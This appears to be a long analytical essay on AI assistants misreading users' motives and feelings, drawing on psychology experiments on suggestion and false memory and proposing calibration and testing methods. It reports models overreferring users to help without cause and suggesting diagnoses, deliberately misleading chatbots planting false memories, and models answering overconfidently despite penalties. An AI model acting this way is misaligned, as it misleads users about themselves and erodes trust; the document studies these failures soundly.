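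In its 2026 prompt, Anthropic warns Claude against "negative or condescending assumptions" about users' abilities, judgment or follow-through. This would discourage "You are rationalizing", but Claude could still tell someone who is relieved that "This must be painful", because that assumption is neither negative nor condescending. OpenAI's admission about emotions also covers sympathetic mistakes like this one, but it describes a fault in an old model and is not a rule for new ones.

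Both companies also want their models to notice distress, so it matters how they define its signs. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* criticizes Anthropic's 2025 instructions for Claude's memory feature, which listed remarks like "talking to you helps" as indicators of dependency. A person might say that to a friend or a hairdresser. If Claude treats it as a warning sign, it will see dependency in many people who are only being polite.

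The 2026 prompt has a more useful instruction for everyday tasks. When a request leaves out minor details, Claude should assume the person wants a reasonable attempt "now, not to be interviewed first". For the promotion message, Claude should therefore write the note. Under the same prompt, Claude should avoid questions that assess the user's safety in a possible mental health crisis, and should either express concern directly or offer resources. That may suit someone in obvious danger, but if Claude expresses concern when the signs are weak, it assumes something that a question could have left open.

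### Why nobody knows how often it happens

No company or research group appears to have published how often assistants attribute false motives or feelings to users in real conversations. Sharma and colleagues come closest, with a category that covers distorted beliefs about the user's identity and abilities. But that category also includes cases where Claude told users they were prophets, and the researchers don't report mistaken claims about motives separately. They also removed conversations in which users seemed to have malicious intent, so their data can't be used to measure how often Claude wrongly suspects people.

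Safety audits mostly look for other failures. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which examines 20,000 real conversations with a mental health assistant, argues that safety depends partly on interpreting what users disclose appropriately, but it doesn't report how often the assistant made false attributions. Anthropic reports that its models refused at most 0.075% of harmless test requests about suicide and self-harm, but refusal rates don't measure false attributions either. A model could answer a suicide prevention researcher's question and still tell her that she must be struggling herself.

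Complaint counts can't show how often an assistant misreads users. Suppose one assistant misreads 1,000 people a day in a gentle tone and 5% of them complain, while another misreads 300 people a day bluntly and 20% complain. The first receives 50 complaints and the second 60, so the second looks worse even though it misreads far fewer people. Some complaints will also come from people the assistant read correctly, including people who are ill and don't know it.

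Another problem with approval ratings is that people can be pleased with a conversation that misled them. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs received more approval than average. Approval was well below average only when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. A user who believes a false account of her motives has no reason yet to regret the conversation and may well give it a thumbs-up.

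## What happens when people are told false things about themselves

Since the 1940s, psychologists have given people made-up personality profiles, false records of their own choices and symptoms, and invented stories about their childhoods. These experiments show fairly well how people can come to believe false things about themselves. Researchers know much less about what users do when they recognize that an assistant has misread them.

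### Descriptions that fit everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Bertram Forer described giving the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about hobbies, ambitions and similar topics. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it, but all the sketches were identical. They consisted of 13 statements, largely from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Thirty-four students gave the sketch a 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics, and the average rating was 4.26.

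Most of these students were right about themselves. All but one agreed that they tended to be self-critical, and they probably were. Their mistake was to credit the questionnaire with revealing it. Only one student rated the questionnaire below 4, and even the student who accepted just five of the 13 statements rated it 4 or higher. Students' ratings were not significantly related to how many statements they thought were true.

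Statements that fit nearly everyone can therefore lead people to trust a source too much. If an assistant tells a user who declined a promotion that she can be hard on herself, she may be readier to believe that she is also afraid of failing, which may fit few of the people who decline promotions. Forer didn't test whether accepting the first kind of statement makes people readier to accept the second. He concluded that people's overall verdict on a personality sketch is more misleading than their verdicts on single statements. For instance, only 12 students accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic". A thumbs-up for a whole conversation is misleading in the same way, because it doesn't show which statements the user accepted.

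Forer's result, also commonly called the Barnum effect, still holds. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a brief fake test online. Of these, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

Telling people that a prediction about them came from an AI doesn't seem to make them more skeptical of it. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) had 238 people play an investment game and then read fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Participants rated the "AI" predictions about as valid as the personality psychology ones, and 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones on a seven-point scale. The study tested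 how people respond to the AI label, not how they respond to text written by a model.

A randomly chosen half of the participants received unfavorable predictions and rated them 1.19 points less valid than the other half rated their favorable ones. If people treat readings of their motives in the same way, the false ones they accept will tend to be flattering. A user who turned down a job because of the commute might reject "You are rationalizing" but accept "You hold yourself to very high standards" as the explanation.

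### Defending a choice one didn't make

People can also defend a choice they did not make. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on choice blindness, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of 15 trials, the researchers used a card trick to hand them the other photograph. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected.

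People sometimes accept false reports of their own political opinions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each person, two of which the tablet had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest. A week later, they gave answers on the opposite side from their original ones for 41% of the alterations they had accepted, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers.

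That comparison exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they held less confidently, and such opinions may change anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fairer, since the tablet chose at random which to change. On this comparison, the false answers shifted opinions toward them by about 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and the shift was still about 5 points a week later. The lasting effect is small, but the researchers found the same pattern again with 232 people.

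Half of the participants also had to explain their supposed opinions. Among those who accepted a false answer, the ones who explained it moved almost 10 points further on the second survey. But across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining made no significant difference. If the effect is real, an assistant that asks a user to say more about a fear she doesn't have could help convince her of it.

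Other researchers have found weaker effects. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina, and participants were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 participants rated how likable faces were, then missed about 41% of the changes researchers made to their ratings. But when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating in only 3% of trials, so people can clearly fail to object to a false statement without believing it.

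The effect also occurs with text from language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Developers train models on preferences like these, and a rater's stated reason for liking a reply may be a poor guide to why they chose it.

In all of these experiments, researchers gave people false reports of what they had just said or done. An assistant does the same if it writes "As you said, you don't feel ready" to someone who never said that. "You may be afraid of failing" is easier for the user to disagree with, because it is recognizably the assistant's own idea.

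### Inflated symptoms

*Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (Van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach, 2019) describes the experiment that comes closest to an assistant misreading a user. The researchers asked 80 university students how often they had experienced 39 symptoms, such as tension and sleepiness, on a scale from 0 to 5. A bogus computer program then showed each student their scores for six of the symptoms. Four scores were correct, and the researchers had raised the other two, chosen at random, by two points.

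Forty-nine students accepted both false scores, and 35 of them wrote explanations that fitted the inflated score better than their own answer. When the students filled in the symptom list again in the same session, those who had accepted the false scores rated the two inflated symptoms much higher than before, and the four correctly reported symptoms only moderately higher.

Social pressure is unlikely to explain this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*, the researchers presented the program as a trial version, encouraged students to voice doubts, and showed appreciation when they rejected a score. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to judge how strong their symptoms are because symptoms are so vague. If so, people's beliefs about their motives should be at least as easy to distort, because most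 people have no clearer sense of how much a fear contributed to a decision than of how tense they were last year.

In a similar study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms*, 63% of students didn't notice that an interviewer had inflated two of their answers, and a week later they rated those symptoms higher than the others. Students who noticed were unaffected. *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* found less clear evidence that people absorbed false scores when the scores were too low. It may therefore be easier to persuade someone that she is suffering than that she is fine, which is a reason for models to be cautious about saying "This must be painful."

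A higher rating doesn't establish that a student felt worse, though. Someone who trusts the program's record may simply copy it.

### Memories of things that never happened

An analyst who gives a patient a false account of a forgotten event may cause the patient to "remember" it. This is the most serious form of Grünbaum's worry about suggestion.

*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the experiments that began with Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell's 1995 study. Loftus and Pickrell sent 24 students a booklet with three true childhood stories, supplied by a relative, and an invented one about getting lost in a mall at about age five. After two interviews, about 25% of the students had adopted the false memory. A replication with 123 people, published in 2023, found a rate of 35%.

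Repetition helps false memories form. In one of the studies that Drouin and colleagues review, researchers asked 51 students about invented events, such as spilling punch on a bride's parents. No student recalled an invented event in the first interview, but 18% did in the second and 25% in the third. An assistant that repeats the same explanation over many conversations might have more influence than the experiments with one-time feedback suggest.

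Psychologists still disagree about how easily people form false memories. Andrews and Brewin (2025) argue in *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* that memories of wholly fictional events are difficult to implant. Their reanalysis of the 2023 replication drew rebuttals from the researchers who had run the replication and from others. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as remembering. One study reported that 70% of students recalled a crime they had never committed, but other researchers who separated memories from beliefs put the figure at 26% to 30%.

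An assistant that misreads a user may harm her by giving her a false belief about her past, even if she forms no memory to match. She can believe that a childhood humiliation made her fear failure without being able to picture it. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) cite strong evidence in *Unringing the bell* that people's behavior depends more on believing in an event than on remembering it. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it, and Greene and colleagues report that false memories of this kind can make people less willing to eat the food.

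The stakes are far higher when the supposed event is sexual abuse. Loftus and others have argued that therapy created some of the memories of abuse that adults recovered during treatment. Critics, including people who treat trauma, object when courts apply findings from small samples and loosely defined categories to people who may have been abused. Drouin and colleagues report that most memory experts doubt that people often repress traumatic memories, but that many clinicians and laypeople believe they do.

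*The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* reviews accounts by people who recovered memories of abuse and later retracted them. Therapy, often with a therapist who firmly believed in repression, had played a vital role in producing the memories. The accounts show how much damage a therapist may do by treating a missing memory as a sign that something terrible happened. They can't be used to estimate how often recovered memories are false, because they come only from people who changed their minds, and those people may also misremember their therapy.

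Correction usually helps. Greene and colleagues describe an experiment in which 56% of people reported a false childhood memory after strongly suggestive interviews. The share fell to 23% after the researchers explained how such memories arise. A year later, after a full debriefing, about 25% still remembered the event or believed it had happened. Users of chat assistants get no debriefing and may never learn that there was anything to correct.

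### False details from a chatbot

Chatbots can plant false memories of recent events. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024). Some then answered 25 questions about it, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants later remembered as real.

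| How participants answered the questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the memory test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked the questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also commented on each answer | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The last chatbot had instructions to agree with and reinforce whatever the participant answered. When a participant confirmed that there was a camera by the car, it praised their attention to detail and elaborated on the car. These comments seem to have added about ten percentage points to the effect of the questions alone. This group's gap with people who received no misleading questions shrank from 26 points to 16 in a week, because those people's memories got worse too.

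The question was worded as if the false detail were true, much as one model's question in Baldo and colleagues' study was worded as if a client feared other people's opinions.

In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), 180 people read an article. Discussing it with a misleading chatbot led to more false recollections than reading a misleading summary did, so conversation may be more persuasive than plain text. But the chatbots in both studies were deliberately misleading, and people misremembered a stranger's crime or an article, not their own lives.

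### When the user knows the reading is wrong

A user who recognizes that the assistant has misread her is partly protected, like the students who noticed that their scores were inflated. She may still trust the assistant less afterward or tell it less.

Interviews provide a little evidence about this. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a few participants thought a chatbot's empathy was misplaced when the chatbot had just failed at a task. One felt manipulated because it skipped over the problem and "just reacts to my irritation". This participant really was irritated, so even an accurate remark about someone's feelings can reduce trust if it replaces help. An inaccurate remark would probably do no better.

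The same study links feeling understood to telling the chatbot more. Some participants shared details of grief and trauma, and one talked to a chatbot at length after losing their father. Users who feel misread might well tell it less, as patients sometimes go quiet when their relationship with a therapist is strained. The chatbot would then have even less information for its next guess. But disclosing less isn't always bad. One participant worried about how easily people give away their medical history when caught up in a conversation.

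A false suspicion of bad intent may instead lead users to withhold information or lie. The archer in OpenAI's example has a reason to leave out the archery next time, or to claim that the question is for a school physics project. This too is a guess, because no published experiment appears to have had a chatbot make false claims about the motives of randomly chosen users and then measured what those users felt, believed or later disclosed.

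### From the laboratory to a conversation

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a user that she is afraid of failing. She believes it, and a year later she turns down a job she would have enjoyed, thinking she couldn't cope. Researchers have tested parts of this story separately. People accept false scores from a computer, they describe themselves differently for at least a week, and a false belief about the past can change what they eat. Nobody has tested whether people accept a false motive from a chatbot, or whether believing it affects a decision as important as taking a job.

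The laboratory results could overstate the danger. Researchers designed the false information to be hard to notice, and many participants were students with little reason to care about a sleepiness score. Someone making a career decision has thought about it for longer and has friends to ask. The results could also understate the danger, since most participants received the false information in a single session, while some people talk to an assistant about themselves every day.

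### Whose word counts

An assistant might also wrong a user without doing her any measurable harm. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of killing her partner, but the partner's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. For Fricker, the father wrongs Marge as someone who knows things, whatever else follows from his mistake.

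Suppose a user tells the assistant, "No, it's the hours", and it replies that fear of failure is often hard to admit. The assistant has treated her answer as a symptom when it should have treated it as information, especially since she is usually in the best position to know her own motives.

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice doesn't fit this case perfectly, because she excludes innocent mistakes, and a model that discounts every user's denials equally isn't prejudiced against anyone in particular. The concept fits better if a model gives less credence to users who have mentioned depression, just as analytic clinicians saw more disturbance in a man when researchers labeled him a patient. It is debatable whether a model can be unjust, but a developer can be unjust in training one to treat disagreement as resistance.

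A good reply to this argument is that people do deceive themselves, and a friend who has watched someone turn down four promotions she said she wanted would be failing her by keeping quiet. Never questioning her account could also be condescending, as if she couldn't cope with being doubted. Fricker thinks hearers should give a person's word the credit that the evidence supports, which may be less than complete belief, so her view allows a friend to express doubt.

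The friend can ask, "You wanted the last four as well. Is it really the hours?", but she has to be willing to learn from the answer. If she hears that there is now a baby at home, she should drop the idea or at least hold it less firmly. An assistant that has only two typed sentences doesn't know about any earlier promotions, so it could justify asking a question at most, and a user who only wants a note may not want even that.

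An assistant can also believe a user about some things and doubt her about others. If she writes that the neighbors are broadcasting her thoughts, the assistant has strong reason to doubt her about the neighbors, but not when she says that she is frightened and hasn't slept.

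## How to test and calibrate an interpretive claim

Nobody can directly observe a user's fear of failing, but people can check predictions that follow from the claim that she has it. Testing a single claim takes a few minutes and one or two questions, but measuring how often a model's claims are right requires a study with many people.

### Testing one claim

Suppose a user gives a reason for a decision: "I've decided not to apply for the promotion. The hours are too long. Help me write a short note to my manager." Before replying "You are afraid of failing," an assistant can test that claim in five steps.

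1. Quote the words the claim relies on.
2. List the rival explanations, including the one the user gave.
3. Write down what each explanation predicts.
4. Find a question that she would answer differently depending on which explanation is true.
5. Decide, before she answers, which answer would count against the claim.

The claim has little support at the first step. The only words the assistant can quote for it are "I've decided not to apply", which fit every explanation equally well, and the sentence about the hours supports a competing one. If the assistant has to paraphrase the message as "she is holding herself back" to make its case, the evidence comes from the assistant's wording instead of the user's message.

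The table covers the next three steps, with two questions the assistant could ask.

| Explanation | Would she apply if she could keep her present hours? | Would she want the job, as it is, if she were certain to do it well? |
|---|---|---|
| The hours are too long (her own explanation) | Yes | No |
| She is afraid of failing | No, or she raises a new objection | Yes |
| She dislikes managing people | No | No |
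| She expects a better offer elsewhere | No | No |

The second question tests the fear best, because only that explanation predicts a yes. Offering her a trial period with a guaranteed way back would be a weaker test, since someone unsure whether she would like managing people might also want a trial.

In the fifth step, the assistant commits to dropping the claim if she answers no to the second question. Suppose that 5% of people who decline promotions do so out of fear, and that 70% of those who are afraid would answer yes, compared with 10% of everyone else. A yes raises the probability of fear from 5% to about 27%, and a no lowers it to under 2%. One good question can therefore nearly rule out fear, but it can't establish it.

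Her answers are also predictions about an imaginary job, and people can be wrong about what they would do. And she only asked for a note. When a claim fails at the first step, as this one does, the assistant should normally write the note and skip the other four steps. The full procedure makes more sense when a user asks why she keeps turning down jobs she says she wants.

### Comparing a model with what writers report

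Researchers can measure how often a model is right by asking people for their reasons privately and before the model has said anything, because a person who has already read "You are afraid of failing" may adopt the idea. For the promotion example, researchers could recruit people who had recently turned down a job, collect the messages they would send to an assistant, and have them rate twenty possible reasons on a confidential form. The model would see only the messages.

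In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Human readers and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labeled the same posts.

| Who labeled the posts | Share of their labels that matched the writer's | Share of the writer's labels they found |
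|---|---|---|
| Readers of the writer's age group, gender and race | 38% | 29% |
| Readers who differed on at least two of these | 36% | 24% |
| Language models | 38% | 50% |

These figures are unweighted averages across the categories. The models found more of what the writers reported than human readers did, but their labels were no more likely to be correct. The models also generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so a developer who checked only that agreement would have overestimated their accuracy. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But the writers had labeled what their posts expressed, which should be easier to recognize than a motive they never mentioned.

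Other studies report similar results. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), which studies emotions in customer service conversations, observers' labels agreed poorly with participants' own (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.21). *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) cites research in which observers consistently agreed with each other more than with the person they observed. It also finds that models trained on observers' labels do worse when tested on people's own reports. A model that learned defense levels from two annotators' labels might lose accuracy in the same way.

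Researchers can also test models against words that people wrote for their own purposes. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the words that writers used to name their own feelings in more than 33,000 Reddit posts, then asked models to fill them in. In one post about landing a film role, the hidden word was "afraid" rather than the "excited" a reader might guess, because the writer had no acting experience and the director didn't know. Models seldom produced the exact word, though some captured the basic emotions behind it. This design avoids suggestion because the writers named their feelings before any researcher was involved. However, it covers only feelings that people chose to name in public, and a model may have seen some of the posts in training.

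*ThoughtTrace* (2026) comes closest to an assistant's situation. It pairs real conversations between users and models with the users' own thoughts. It reports that models have difficulty inferring these thoughts and that the thoughts help predict what users do.

Users' later behavior is a useful second check. If a model concludes that some users didn't apply for a job out of fear and others because of the long hours, it could make sealed predictions about which of them will apply when a similar job with shorter hours comes up. If those predictions are no more accurate than ones based on the users' stated reasons, attributing hidden motives has not improved prediction.

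### The swap control

Asking people whether a reading fits them is easier, but many will accept a description that fits nearly everyone, as Forer's students did. A swap control measures how much of the acceptance comes from such general descriptions. Researchers have a model write a reading of each person, then show each person their own reading and a stranger's, unlabeled and in random order.

If 70% of people accept their own reading and 65% accept one written for a stranger, only 5 percentage points of the acceptance are specific to the person. A developer who measured only the first figure would report that 70% of users find the model perceptive, even though most of them would also have accepted a stranger's reading.

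The stranger must have written a message similar to the user's. If researchers gave the user who turned down a promotion a reading meant for someone with a cheating boyfriend, she would reject it because of the subject, and the model would look more accurate than it is. Researchers should also remove anything from the readings that merely repeats the message, such as "The hours are too long for you", which she will recognize as hers because she typed it.

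If one group saw only their own readings and another saw only strangers', each group would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as 5 points. Showing everyone both readings usually requires fewer people. Even a large gap wouldn't prove the readings were true, because a model could pick up what each person likes to believe about themselves. No published study appears to have used this control on a model's readings of users' motives.

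### Messages with nothing to find

A test also needs messages that give no reason to attribute anything, because a model that attributes fear to everyone will correctly identify every frightened user. For *Please Reach Out* (2026), Benson, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 840 short messages based on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. A quarter of them mention no symptom. All eight models they tested referred the user to professional help in response to one of these, "My energy levels have not changed much". The remark is slightly ambiguous, but most people who make it probably need no referral.

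Researchers can also write pairs of messages that differ in one cue, then check whether the model's reading changes when it should. Benson and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs for a user to send before disclosing a symptom. In one pair, the user enjoys time with friends and family for half the week. She spends the other half working in the neutral version, and feels "very low and barely able to force a smile" in the troubled version. Compared with no earlier message, the troubled versions raised the rate of referrals in two models and lowered it in one. The neutral versions lowered it in six, perhaps because the models treated signs that the user was coping well as evidence that she needed less help.

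For the promotion message, one pair of versions could differ only in whether the user includes "after three years of working toward it", which gives some reason to suspect disappointment. Another pair could differ only in whether she mentions a history of depression, which is little evidence of why she declined this job. A good model would change its interpretation more in response to the first detail than the second.

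### What each kind of right answer leaves out

A private report is the best evidence of what people believe about themselves, but it is weaker evidence of causes. Shoppers who preferred the right-hand pair in a row of identical stockings, for example, credited its quality rather than its position. Some people won't admit to fear even on a confidential form. Asking "Were you afraid of failing?" may also suggest the fear to someone who had never thought of it, so it should be one item among many.

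Behavior is harder to fake than words, but a single act has many possible causes. A user who applies for the next job may have overcome a fear, or she may have had more time because a sick parent recovered. Expert labels are easy to collect for thousands of messages, but experts can all misread a message in the same way. Researchers know the correct answer in invented cases only because they wrote it themselves.

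These sources of error differ, so an interpretation that agrees with several kinds of evidence deserves more trust than one that agrees with only one. If a user's private report mentions fear, her later choices fit it, and the model named it from her message alone, all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. When her report and her behavior conflict, researchers should record the case as unresolved rather than pick whichever answer favors the model.

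### Calibration and the Brier score

A model that is often wrong can still be useful if its stated confidence shows when to doubt it. For example, an assistant might make 300 claims about users' motives and give each one a confidence of 90%, 60% or 30%.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 0.21 |

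The assistant is well calibrated at 30% and overconfident at the two higher levels. The Brier score sums this up in one number. For each claim, let p be the stated probability and y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the average of

(p − y)²

Lower is better, and this assistant scores 0.27. If it had stated 60%, 45% and 30%, matching how often it was right, it would have scored about 0.23.

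*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' confidence, uses this score because a model gets the best result on average by reporting what it really believes. To see why, suppose a claim has a probability q of being true and the model states p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the score worse.

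Scores are comparable only between models that judged the same cases. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than the score of the assistant in the table, even after its correction. If 5% of users are afraid of failing, an assistant that assigns every user a 5% chance scores 0.0475 without learning anything about any of them.

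*CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence before and after a model reasons, notes that a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong. In the table, 135 of the 300 claims are true, so an assistant that stated 45% confidence in every claim would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding when to speak. Researchers therefore also need to check whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones.

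### How well calibrated models are about feelings

There is little evidence on how well calibrated models are about mental states, and none of it appears to concern hidden motives. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) measured the confidence of six open models on an emotion-recognition test. Their average confidence, based on the probabilities they assigned to their own answers, ranged from 92% to 99.8%, while their accuracy ranged from 71% to 84%.

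Asking the models how confident they were gave different results. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence averaged 47%, but it was right 84% of the time, so it was underconfident by this measure and overconfident by the other. Mistral-Nemo's stated confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. A developer therefore has to test the exact signal the assistant will use, on the model it will run on.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that, on more general tasks, models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard questions, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this also holds for claims about motives, a model will be most overconfident when the user's message contains the least evidence about them.

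Repeating the question doesn't show whether an interpretation is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. Galat and Rizoiu's council of models was often consistently wrong about rare defense levels, and on several of them it was more accurate when its answers varied between runs than when they stayed the same. One was disavowal, the level that includes rationalization, where a developer who trusted only stable answers would have kept the less accurate ones.

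### Coverage and abstention

A model can make fewer errors by abstaining in some cases, but this lowers its coverage, the share of cases in which it makes a claim. If the assistant in the table makes all 300 claims, 55% of them are wrong. If it makes only the claims in which its confidence is at least 60%, its coverage falls to two-thirds and its error rate to about 48%. With a threshold of 90%, it covers a third of cases and is still wrong in 40% of them. Abstaining lowers this assistant's error rate, but its claims aren't reliable at any confidence level.

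In defense labeling, models can abstain by choosing "Needs More Information", but they rarely do so correctly. One of Na and colleagues' fine-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, never got this label right, and several systems in the later competition also scored zero on it.

The fourth-place team did better, according to *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026*. It gave its model extra training examples of rare labels and, after training, adjusted the model's label scores to make rare labels easier to select. This adjustment substantially improved recognition of messages with too little context. The tradeoff was that the system correctly identified 179 high-adaptive messages, compared with about 200 for the other leading systems.

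The adjustment is encouraging because it is easy to make and doesn't require a better model. But it changes how readily the model abstains without improving its understanding of the message, and the test set contained very few messages with this label. An assistant would also need a different setting, because the annotators seldom thought that a message lacked context, whereas a short request for help with a note almost always lacks enough context to identify a motive.

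### A threshold for speaking

How confident an assistant should be before it speaks depends on what an error costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use a simple rule for exam questions that also works here. A correct claim gains 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and silence scores 0. If the claim has a probability c of being true, speaking is worth

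c − λ(1 − c)

This is above zero only when c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). If a wrong reading loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the assistant should offer a reading only when c is above 75%. If it loses nine times as many, the threshold is 90%. With the threefold penalty, a claim that is true of 30% of the people who hear it, like the fear of failing in the earlier example with a 5% base rate, would lose 1.8 points each time on average.

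The assistant can also ask the user whether its reading is right. Suppose the question takes up 0.2 points' worth of her time and patience, and her answer settles the matter. The assistant then gets the full point if the reading is right and does no harm if it is wrong, so asking is worth c − 0.2, where c is the probability that the reading is right.

| Chance that the reading is right | Say nothing | State it | Ask |
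|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| 30% | 0 | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice between 20% and about 93%. Below that range the question isn't worth her time, and above it the assistant might as well say what it thinks.

The range in which asking is best shrinks if she can't answer reliably. If only half of the people who have the fear would recognize it when asked, asking is worth 0.5c − 0.2 and is best only when c is between 40% and 80%. Asking is worth less if the user is in a hurry, which shrinks the range further. At a 5% chance, which is all the promotion message supports, saying nothing is best in both versions.

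Nobody has measured how much harm false readings of motives do, so developers have to choose how much weight to give that harm. Choosing the weight openly is better than leaving it to a model's default behavior, because other people can then dispute it.

Models don't apply such a rule well by themselves. Wang and colleagues told ten models, mostly from 2025, that they would lose up to 100 points for wrong answers to hard exam questions. The models still answered almost everything, even when instructed to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored better.

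All ten models still scored below zero on the hardest exam under high penalties, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The threshold works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and these models were far too confident. Exam questions also have definite answers, so models might behave differently when the subject is a person's feelings.

When Galat and Rizoiu let agents propose corrections to their defense labels, both the agents and the human operators ignored warnings that the evidence for a correction was weak. Only a program that automatically rejected such corrections prevented the damage. The equivalent for an assistant would be a separate check that removes unsupported claims about the user before she sees the reply.

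### When silence costs more

The calculation so far assumes no penalty for silence, which is wrong when a user may be in danger. Suppose saying nothing about a real case loses 20 points. The threshold for speaking then falls from 75% to 12.5%, and asking becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 1%. An assistant that waited until it was 75% sure would stay silent in most of the cases that should worry it.

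Models do miss such cases. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with one open model, OLMo-2-32b. In each conversation, they revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and judged the model's replies.

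The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek support. But if the client's first message mentioned past suicidal thoughts, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk about 27% of the time, compared with about 85% for past self-injury without suicidal intent. Acknowledgments of risk became more common as the conversation went on. The model invited the client to keep talking in 14% of its replies, and these invitations became rarer as the client revealed more. By the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation after a mention of self-injury was under 1%.

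The percentages come from one 2025 model and fictional clients, so they may not apply to current assistants. The pattern is still worrying, because a person who has just revealed something painful may feel dismissed when the conversation is cut short. Judd and colleagues cite research in which asking people about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them.

Models could avoid much of this failure without inferring anything. When someone mentions past suicidal thoughts, a model can acknowledge them by responding to what the person said. Other messages do require a guess. One of Benson and colleagues' messages, "I want to go away forever", could be about emigrating. When users wrote something like this, all eight models nearly always referred them to some kind of help. That was the right response, although it meant attributing to users a thought they hadn't stated.

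The models were less consistent about what help to offer. Four of the eight rarely gave a helpline number overall, though one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, often did when a message implied suicidal thoughts. When Gemma-3-12B gave one, it came after 885 words on average, and a distressed reader may have stopped reading by then. Most models made fewer than half as many referrals when they were given a fictional character to play, even though a user can be in real distress while talking to a character.

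In the same study, models claimed too much. In 23.5% of 336 replies, sampled evenly across severity levels, they suggested that the user might have a clinical condition such as depression. The rate ranged from 7.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.2% for Gemma-3-12B. The mental health first aid guidelines that Benson and colleagues used advise helpers to refer people to professionals and not to diagnose them. A model can do both, because "Here is a number you can call at any time" doesn't assert anything about the user.

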